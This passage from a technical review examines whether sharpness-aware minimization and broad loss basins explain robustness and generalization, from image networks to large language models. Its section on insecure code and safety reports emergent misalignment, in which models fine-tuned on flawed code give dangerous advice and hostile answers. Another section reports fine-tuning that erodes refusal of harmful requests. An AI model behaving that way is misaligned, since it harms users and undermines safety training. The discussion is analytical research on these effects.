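SAM can considerably improve accuracy on corrupted images, but so far the gain looks like a by-product of better accuracy in general. In the matched CIFAR-10 comparison by Mason-Williams and colleagues, SAM made the networks sharper but raised accuracy by 7.7 points on corrupted images and 7.4 points on clean ones, so the gap between the two hardly changed.

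Networks pruned of most of their weights to make them faster are often less robust to corruption. In *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026) report that existing sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) methods help such networks only a little. SAM perturbs the weights by a total length ρ, so each weight moves further when there are fewer of them. They therefore adjust ρ to keep the mean absolute perturbation roughly constant. With 80% to 90% of the weights removed, their networks were more robust on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and a 100-class version of ImageNet-C than the alternatives they tested. These results come from the method's designers, and they suggest that whether SAM helps can depend on the choice of ρ.

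*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) examined which adversarial attacks SAM resists. Some attacks exploit peculiarities of one network and don't fool others, while some change features that many networks use. SAM sharply reduced the share of network-specific attacks and gave some protection against small perturbations, but it left the robustness of the learned features largely unchanged. SAM could therefore help with small changes to pixels, but these results give no reason to expect better performance on sketches or at new camera sites.

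### Is flatness the cause?

Several researchers attribute SAM's success at least partly to something other than flatness. Schapiro and Zhao cite a 2023 finding by Wen and colleagues that low sharpness does not account for all of SAM's generalization benefits. A direct test is to find a task on which some flat solutions generalize well and other, equally flat ones generalize badly. If flatness is the whole cause, SAM should be equally likely to reach either kind. If it avoids the ones that generalize badly, something else in its update rule must be responsible.

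*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) reports experiments on grokking, the late jump in test accuracy described earlier, in modular arithmetic, images and language. SAM produced the flattest solutions, but on tasks where the cause of grokking is understood, those solutions failed to generalize even without a change of domain, unless training also included a factor such as weight decay. Adding SAM to weight decay made the transition to generalization much faster.

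*Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that, even for convex losses, SAM can converge to a sharp minimum when a flat one exists, and that it can generalize poorly. These worst-case constructions rule out a general guarantee that SAM finds flat minima or generalizes well, but they don't show how often it fails in practice.

Another explanation is that SAM learns features of lower rank, a finding Schapiro and Zhao credit to separate work by Andriushchenko and colleagues. Rank is the number of independent directions in which the features vary. For example, a layer might compute 512 features that vary in only 50 independent directions. Low rank could help on new domains if the discarded directions carry noise, but hurt if they carry information the new domain requires. To separate the effect of rank from that of flatness, researchers could reduce rank during ordinary training, for instance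 with a narrow layer, and check whether accuracy improves when sharpness stays the same. They could also run SAM with a penalty that keeps the rank high.

*Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) describes another explanation for SAM's resistance to wrong labels. Baek and colleagues attribute this resistance to an effect on the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that measures how strongly the outputs respond to small changes. Penalizing the Jacobian directly, without the uphill step, would show whether this effect is enough to produce the resistance.

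Some newer variants would make such tests harder to interpret. *EMASAM* (2026) avoids computing the extra gradient by moving the weights away from their running average instead of up the slope. It also uses the averaged weights as the final model. Weight averaging improves out-of-distribution accuracy on its own, so any gain could come from the averaging.

### More balanced features

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) give the explanation most directly relevant to misleading cues. They argue that SAM holds back features the network has already learned well, which leaves more room for others. If the training labels agree with both an easy feature and a hard one, ordinary training tends to learn mainly the easy one. SAM should learn both, so the network can still use the hard feature if the easy one no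 longer predicts the label.

They tested this on images with two labelled features each. After training, they froze the network and trained a new final layer to recognize one feature at a time, using a small balanced set in which the two features were unrelated. The table gives this layer's error rate in per cent. Waterbirds shows land and water birds against land and water backgrounds. The last two datasets combine MNIST digits with pictures from CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST.

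| Dataset | Easier feature | SGD | SAM | Harder feature | SGD | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | Hair color | 10.9 | 8.7 | Gender | 20.9 | 15.1 |
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | 11.7 | 7.8 | Background | 21.8 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | Digit | 0.1 | 0.1 | Object | 12.7 | 10.2 |
| FMNIST-MNIST | Digit | 5.8 | 0.3 | Clothing | 11.6 | 10.5 |

SAM improved the representation of the harder feature in all four cases. The improvement is clear for CelebA and CIFAR-MNIST, but no larger than the variation between runs for the other two. In those two cases, SAM improved the representation of the easier feature more than that of the harder one, which fits a general improvement better than a balancing effect.

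A calculation with made-up numbers shows how the balancing could work. Suppose the last layer computes a score v₁φ₁ + v₂φ₂ from an easy feature φ₁ = 2 and a hard feature φ₂ = 0.5, with both weights equal to 1, and a higher score makes the correct label more likely. For the loss log(1 + e^(−score)), ordinary training pushes each feature up in proportion to its weight, so both get a push of 0.076. Now suppose SAM perturbs only these two weights, with ρ = 0.5 to exaggerate the effect. Its uphill step lowers the easy feature's weight more, because that feature is stronger, and the weights become 0.51 for the easy feature and 0.88 for the hard one. The push is then 0.096 for the easy feature and 0.164 for the hard one.

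The uphill step also makes the network less confident about this example, which raises the example's influence on training. In ordinary training, examples that the network already classifies well have little influence, so SAM spreads influence more evenly over the training set.

Springer and colleagues tested this last-layer version of SAM on a simplified task with two pairs of inputs. A straight boundary separated the classes in one pair and a spiral separated them in the other, so either pair was enough to predict the label. SGD learned a poor representation of the spiral, while SAM learned both features well.

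These results are hard to explain by flatness alone. Scimeca and colleagues found that solutions based on the simple cues that networks prefer lay in flatter regions than solutions based on other cues. A method that only sought flat regions should therefore make networks rely more on simple cues and learn the harder features less well, not better.

However, the test shows what information the network contains, not which cue it uses. A network could represent the bird accurately and still base its answer on the water behind it. To benefit from the better features, a user has to retrain the last layer on examples where the misleading cue fails, and such examples are often unavailable for a new domain.

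The last-layer version partly separates the two explanations, because it doesn't directly reduce sharpness in the earlier layers. A stronger test would add the balancing effects to SGD without any uphill step, by giving well-classified examples more weight and slowing the learning of features that the network already represents well. If the harder features improved while adaptive sharpness stayed the same, balanced learning would be sufficient without flatness. The reverse test would lower sharpness while giving each example and feature the same influence as under SGD.

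## What do broad basins mean in large language models?

In research on large language models, a broad basin usually means that random noise in the weights barely changes the model's scores on standard tests. Larger models tolerate more noise. Fine-tuning can still damage a noise-tolerant model with much smaller weight changes, because it moves the weights in particular directions rather than at random. There is little evidence that tolerance to noise helps with unfamiliar prompts.

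### Noise in the weights

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, studied three chat models with about 7 or 8 billion weights each: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-8B. They added Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation α to each weight, tested the model, and repeated the procedure with larger values of α.

They used four tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GSM8K (mathematical word problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks), and AdvBench (harmful requests that the model should refuse). The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's programming score.

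| Noise scale α | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs (%) | 88 | 89 | 86 | 80 | 74 | 45 | 0 |

The same model's scores stayed at exactly 76% on MMLU and 84% on GSM8K up to α = 0.0015. Chen and colleagues describe this shape as a basin with a level floor and steep sides. The description fits those two tests better than it fits programming, where the score had already dropped 8 points at α = 0.003.

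Part of the level floor comes from marking each answer as right or wrong. Suppose a model's logit for the correct next word is 2 higher than for the only serious alternative, so it gives the correct word a probability of 88%. Noise that shrinks the gap to 0.1 lowers the probability to 52%, but the model still picks the correct word. Chen and colleagues found a smooth landscape when they used a score based on probabilities.

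They argue that this threshold is not the whole explanation. At α = 0.01, they asked nine noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B for a plan to hack into a government database. All nine refused, in varying words. Noise can therefore change a model's wording without changing its answer, though one prompt is weak evidence, and there are many ways to phrase a refusal.

The reported noise scales are also hard to reconcile. The paper reports that Qwen2.5-7B's safety score is constant up to α = 0.001, but a statistical test on the same model and benchmark gives 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions leave the score exactly unchanged at α = 0.01. The edge of the safety basin is therefore uncertain by about a factor of ten.

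### Which models and abilities have broader basins

Among six Qwen2.5 models, the larger ones had broader basins. Scores for the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion weights, fell gradually, with no clear floor. The 32-billion-weight model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's.

The noise had the same size for every weight, so the rescaling objection applies. Some of the difference between models could come from the typical size of their weights. Larger models may also be more confident in their correct answers, in which case changing those answers takes more noise.

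Width also varied between abilities. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was about as wide as the general knowledge basin, and the programming basin was narrower. In Mistral, the safety basin was much narrower. Three models that process both images and text had their widest basins for reading text in images and narrower ones for visual reasoning and safety.

Chen and colleagues propose that pretraining forms a broad basin for basic language ability and that later training adds narrower basins for particular skills. However, they tested only finished chat models, so they did not observe the basins forming in this order. Test difficulty could also explain the differences in basin width, since they found wider basins for easier tests. A program can fail because of one wrong character, while a multiple-choice answer needs only one correct letter.

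### Directions that random noise misses

Chen and colleagues got very different results when they searched for the most harmful direction instead of using random noise. They repeatedly adjusted the direction to raise the loss, keeping its length equal to that of the noise. In every model they plotted, all four abilities collapsed at the smallest step along this direction.

Both results are possible because random noise spreads its movement over billions of directions. With 7 billion weights and α = 0.003, the weights move a total distance of about 251, but typically only 0.003 along any single direction chosen in advance. If a model fails once its weights move a distance of 1 in one particular direction, random noise of this size will almost never make it fail, but fine-tuning that moves the weights straight in that direction will make it fail after a distance of 1.

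The table gives the distances between several pairs of models. Alpaca is a set of instructions with example answers.

| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on AdvBench | 0.071 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on Alpaca with a learning rate of 0.000003 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on Alpaca with a learning rate of 0.00001 | 3.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, from the base model to the chat model | 26 |
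| Qwen2.5-7B, from the chat model to its official 1M version | 152 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to the version DeepSeek trained from it | 359 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, to the separately pretrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,821 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that common fine-tuning stays inside the basin, whose radius they put at 251. The DeepSeek model is an exception if its starting model has a basin of the same size. More seriously, staying within that radius doesn't imply safety. The AdvBench run, which trained the model to comply with harmful requests, moved the weights by only about 1/3,500 of the radius.

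They also extended three fine-tuning directions to the same lengths as the random noise. The basin along the direction towards the official 1M version, which they treat as training on similar data, was much like the basin along a random direction. The basin was narrower along the Alpaca direction. Safety collapsed quickly along the AdvBench direction, while knowledge, mathematics and programming stayed intact. The damage therefore depended on the fine-tuning data as well as the distance.

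Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety training. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset raised the share of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

### How far the guarantee reaches

Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the damage that any fine-tuning can do, even in the worst direction. It uses randomized smoothing, a technique that replaces a model's score with its average score under random noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ, then

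noisy score after fine-tuning ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(noisy score before) − distance / σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. A broader basin allows a larger σ at the same noisy score, which strengthens the guarantee.

With σ = 0.003 and a noisy score of 90%, the guaranteed scores are:

| Distance the weights move | Guaranteed score (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90 |
| 0.001 | 83 |
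| 0.0038 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 2 |
| 3.14 (Alpaca) | Practically 0 |

The guarantee drops to 50% at a distance about 65,000 times shorter than the basin's radius. Even the AdvBench run moved the weights too far for the guarantee to be useful. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that common fine-tuning falls outside the guaranteed region. The theorem also covers only the average score of noisy copies of the model, so it applies to the original model only if noise makes little difference to the score.

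They expect the guarantee to become more useful as models grow, because basins widen and, in theory, very wide networks need smaller weight changes to learn a new task. They acknowledge that current models do not yet meet both conditions.

### Training for a broader basin

Chen and colleagues tested whether a broader basin reduces forgetting by pretraining versions of GPT-2 with 127 million weights on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Their method, GO, adds fresh Gaussian noise to the weights for each example, computes the gradient at the noisy weights, and uses it to update the original weights. Unlike SAM, GO needs only one gradient per update.

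They compared GO with ordinary training, SAM and continuous dropout, which multiplies the numbers passing through the network by random factors. They then either added noise to the weights or fine-tuned the models on other data. The table gives the loss on OpenWebText for the strongest noise (standard deviation 0.035) and for the longest fine-tuning distance. C4 is another collection of web text.

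| Pretraining method | Unchanged | With noise | Fine-tuned on C4 | Fine-tuned on mathematics | Fine-tuned on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (AdamW) | 3.05 | 7.41 | 8.53 | 7.64 | 8.07 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 3.06 | 6.62 | 8.64 | 8.10 | 8.21 |
| SAM, ρ = 1 | 3.08 | 5.01 | 8.26 | 5.88 | 5.55 |
| Continuous dropout, 0.1 | 3.06 | 4.97 | 10.42 | 11.79 | 11.72 |
| Continuous dropout, 0.4 | 3.23 | 3.72 | 7.60 | 7.47 | 7.87 |
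| GO | 3.11 | 3.52 | 6.69 | 4.57 | 5.18 |

Pretraining with GO led to the best noise tolerance and the least forgetting, which is good evidence that it protects what a small model has already learned. In a longer run, fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the OpenWebText loss from 2.94 to 3.49 after ordinary pretraining and from 2.97 to 3.37 after GO. The GO model also learned the new task about as quickly as the ordinarily pretrained model.

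The results are weaker evidence that breadth is the reason. Chen and colleagues describe a strict correspondence between tolerating noise and forgetting less, but the model trained with the weaker form of continuous dropout tolerated noise much better than the ordinary model and forgot far more on every fine-tuning dataset. SAM with ρ = 0.1 also tolerated noise slightly better than ordinary training but forgot slightly more.

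They also argue that random noise sets an upper limit on the damage from benign fine-tuning, because training meant to improve a model should do less harm than random changes. This does not hold when both move the weights the same distance. In the ordinary model, fine-tuning on C4 did more harm than the noise, even though the strongest noise moved the weights by about 394 and the longest fine-tuning run moved them by only 3.9.

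### Longer pretraining

Chen and colleagues found that their small model's basin widened during pretraining, and suggest that continuing to train after the loss has mostly stopped improving could make a model more robust to fine-tuning. But *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that in existing language models, longer pretraining can lead to worse results after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, and after fine-tuning on images and text together.

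The paper calls this catastrophic overtraining and attributes it to "progressive sensitivity", meaning that the longer a model is pretrained, the more damage later changes to its weights do. It also proves that, in a linear model, learning features one after another leads to this sensitivity and eventually to worse results.

A made-up example, simpler than the paper's model, shows how this can happen. Suppose a network has three features. Each depends on the product ab of its two weights, and the correct products are 4, 2 and 1. The loss for each feature is ½(ab − s)², where s is the correct product. The network learns the feature with the largest s first. A feature's weights are both 0 before the network learns it and both √s afterwards. The last column shows the effect of adding noise with variance 1 to every weight, as a stand-in for fine-tuning.

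| Features learned | Loss without noise | Average loss with noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 | 12 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 8 |
| 4 and 2 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 4, 2 and 1 | 0 | 8.5 |

Learning the weakest feature reduces the unchanged network's loss by only 0.5, but the larger weights add 1 to the damage from noise, so the noisy network gets worse. In this example, extra training helps at first and does harm later. Both papers' findings could therefore be correct for different stages of training, but their models also differ in size and data, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

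### Unfamiliar prompts

These measurements all change the weights, whereas an unfamiliar prompt changes the input. Chen and colleagues connect the two through the embedding matrix, a language model's first layer, which stores a vector of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). Replacing one token in a prompt with another has the same effect as keeping the prompt and replacing the first token's vector with the second's. The distance between the two vectors takes the place of the fine-tuning distance in the guarantee.

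This protects only against very small substitutions. With σ = 0.003 and a noisy score of 90%, the guarantee drops to 50% when the vectors are 0.0038 apart. Two vectors of 1,000 numbers that differ by 0.001 in each position are about 0.032 apart. Chen and colleagues give examples of tokens close together, such as "hi" with and without a space before it, but say that only a small fraction of substitutions have a negligible effect.

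They call the argument heuristic and exclude prompts that split into tokens very differently, such as those with random capital letters. A question on an unfamiliar subject is even less like a substitution of nearly identical tokens. They also conclude that larger models are better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules. They base this on the theory and the wider basins, not on a comparison of jailbreak success across model sizes.

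Their GPT-2 experiment is a more direct comparison, though a limited one. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of models pretrained for 300,000 steps and not fine-tuned, on tests that differ in form from ordinary web pages.

| Test | What the model has to do | Ordinary training | GO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Predict the last word of a passage | 32.4 | 32.9 |
| HellaSwag | Choose a sensible continuation | 40.2 | 38.0 |
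| SST-2 | Judge whether a film review is positive | 51.4 | 57.7 |
| WinoGrande | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| ARC-Easy | Answer easier science questions | 44.1 | 41.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | Answer harder science questions | 18.2 | 18.9 |

GO averages 40.1% and ordinary training 39.5%, but GO's whole advantage comes from SST-2. Without SST-2, ordinary training averages 37.2% and GO 36.5%. On SST-2 and WinoGrande, both models score close to the 50% expected from guessing. The noise measurements in the earlier table come from shorter training runs, so they only approximate the breadth of the models tested here. Still, GO greatly increased tolerance to noise in those runs and had no consistent effect on accuracy in these tests.

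The tests don't isolate misleading cues or measure how unfamiliar each question was. HANS tests the effect of a misleading cue more directly, and the flatter BERT models did no better on it.

### Insecure code and safety

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behavior on unrelated prompts. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to answer programming requests with code that had hidden security flaws. The models then gave dangerous advice and hostile answers to unrelated questions, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. Models fine-tuned on secure answers to the same requests did not behave this way.

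Chen and colleagues computed Qwen2.5-7B's gradient on each of the two datasets and moved the weights along the resulting directions. MMLU scores held up about equally well along both, but safety on AdvBench held up over a much shorter distance along the insecure-code direction. The weights can therefore leave the region where the model refuses harmful requests while staying in the region where it answers knowledge questions correctly.

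This describes emergent misalignment more than it explains it, although they present it as an explanation. A narrow safety basin along the insecure-code direction means that a small move in that direction makes the model less safe, but it does not explain why training on insecure code has this effect. Also, AdvBench tests only whether a model refuses harmful requests, whereas emergent misalignment includes hostile answers to harmless questions.

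Two models can fit the same insecure code while one behaves badly only when programming and the other behaves badly in general. The experiment does not compare two such models, so it provides no evidence on which solution has the broader basin. That comparison would matter more for out-of-distribution behavior, because training might favor the solution with the broader basin even if it behaves badly on other prompts.

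### Flatness in reinforcement learning

Some developers train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the answers with rewards above the group's average more likely. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns −1, and one answer in four is right, the right answer gets a normalized score of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

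Le, Ngo Van and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping*, start from the same bound that motivates SAM. Because SAM roughly penalizes the steepness of the loss, they try to keep the gradient small. A token's contribution to the gradient has an upper limit proportional to 1 minus its probability, so unlikely tokens can have the most influence. Their method, GRPO-SG, gives more weight to tokens the model is more confident in. For tokens with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the limits are in the ratio 9 to 1. Weights of 0.5 and 1.5, for example, reduce that ratio to 3 to 1.

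The table gives average scores in per cent. Two earlier methods also treat tokens unequally. The 80/20 method updates the model only on the tokens where it is most uncertain, and AR reduces the influence of unlikely tokens. The averages in the last row are recalculated from the individual scores because two of the published averages do not match them.

| Task and model | GRPO | 80/20 | AR | GRPO-SG |
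|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, first training set, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.6 | 39.9 | 40.4 | 43.0 |
| Mathematics, second training set, Qwen2.5-7B | 41.2 | 41.6 | 41.7 | 42.3 |
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 42 | 50 | 52 | 63 |
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 75 | 85 | 89 | 91 |
| Questions answered with a search tool, Qwen2.5-3B | 13.8 | 18.6 | 23.3 | 27.3 |
| Questions answered with a search tool, Qwen3-4B | 35.5 | 35.4 | 36.1 | 39.7 |

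The search task is the only one with a stated out-of-distribution test, since its seven question sets include some from outside the training domain. With Qwen3-4B, GRPO-SG beat GRPO on six sets and tied on the other, so the gain was not limited to the training domain. About half of the average gain came from one set, Bamboogle. With Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO-SG did worse than GRPO on Bamboogle and better on the other six.

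These results are better evidence that the method works than that flatness explains why. Le and colleagues show that the length of the gradient fluctuated less during training, but this length measures the slope of the loss, not the breadth of a basin, and it is zero at any minimum, sharp or flat. The 80/20 method also beat GRPO on the logic puzzles, although it concentrates on uncertain tokens, whose influence GRPO-SG tends to reduce. Changing which tokens influence training can evidently help for more than one reason.

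### Predicting the results of fine-tuning

A measure of flatness can also be a useful warning sign. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) used one to predict, before the full training run, how well a fine-tuned model would do. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B more than 1,300 times with different datasets and settings. Each run used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

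For each run, they computed 14 features of the dataset, such as its size and the share of near-duplicates, and 10 features of a 100-step training trial. One trial feature roughly measures flatness by how much the loss changes when the weights are perturbed. A model built from many small decision trees then predicted the final MMLU score. On 370 runs not used to train it, 95.1% of its predictions were within 3 percentage points of the true score.

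Flatness and the stability of the loss during the trial influenced the predictor most, but this doesn't show that either one made fine-tuning succeed. A high learning rate, for example, could affect both the flatness measure and the final score. The main ablation also doesn't show how much flatness contributed, because it removed all ten trial features together, which raised the typical error from 1.47 to 3.50 points.

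In one failed run, flatness was 0.41, compared with about 0.6 in successful runs, and the loss was unstable. The dataset also contained many duplicates and outliers. Luo and colleagues lowered the learning rate, changed the optimizer's settings and cleaned the data, and the MMLU score rose from 20.2% to 48.7%. They made these changes together, so the improvement could have come from any of them.

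They did not test separately whether flatness predicts out-of-distribution accuracy. MMLU differs from many fine-tuning datasets, but the scores seem to reflect mainly how much existing knowledge the model kept. Only 2.9% of the held-out runs scored above 70%, while the unmodified model scored 76% in the noise experiments by Chen and colleagues. The two evaluations may differ in detail. The approach also predicted scores well on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and on a smaller set of summarization runs.
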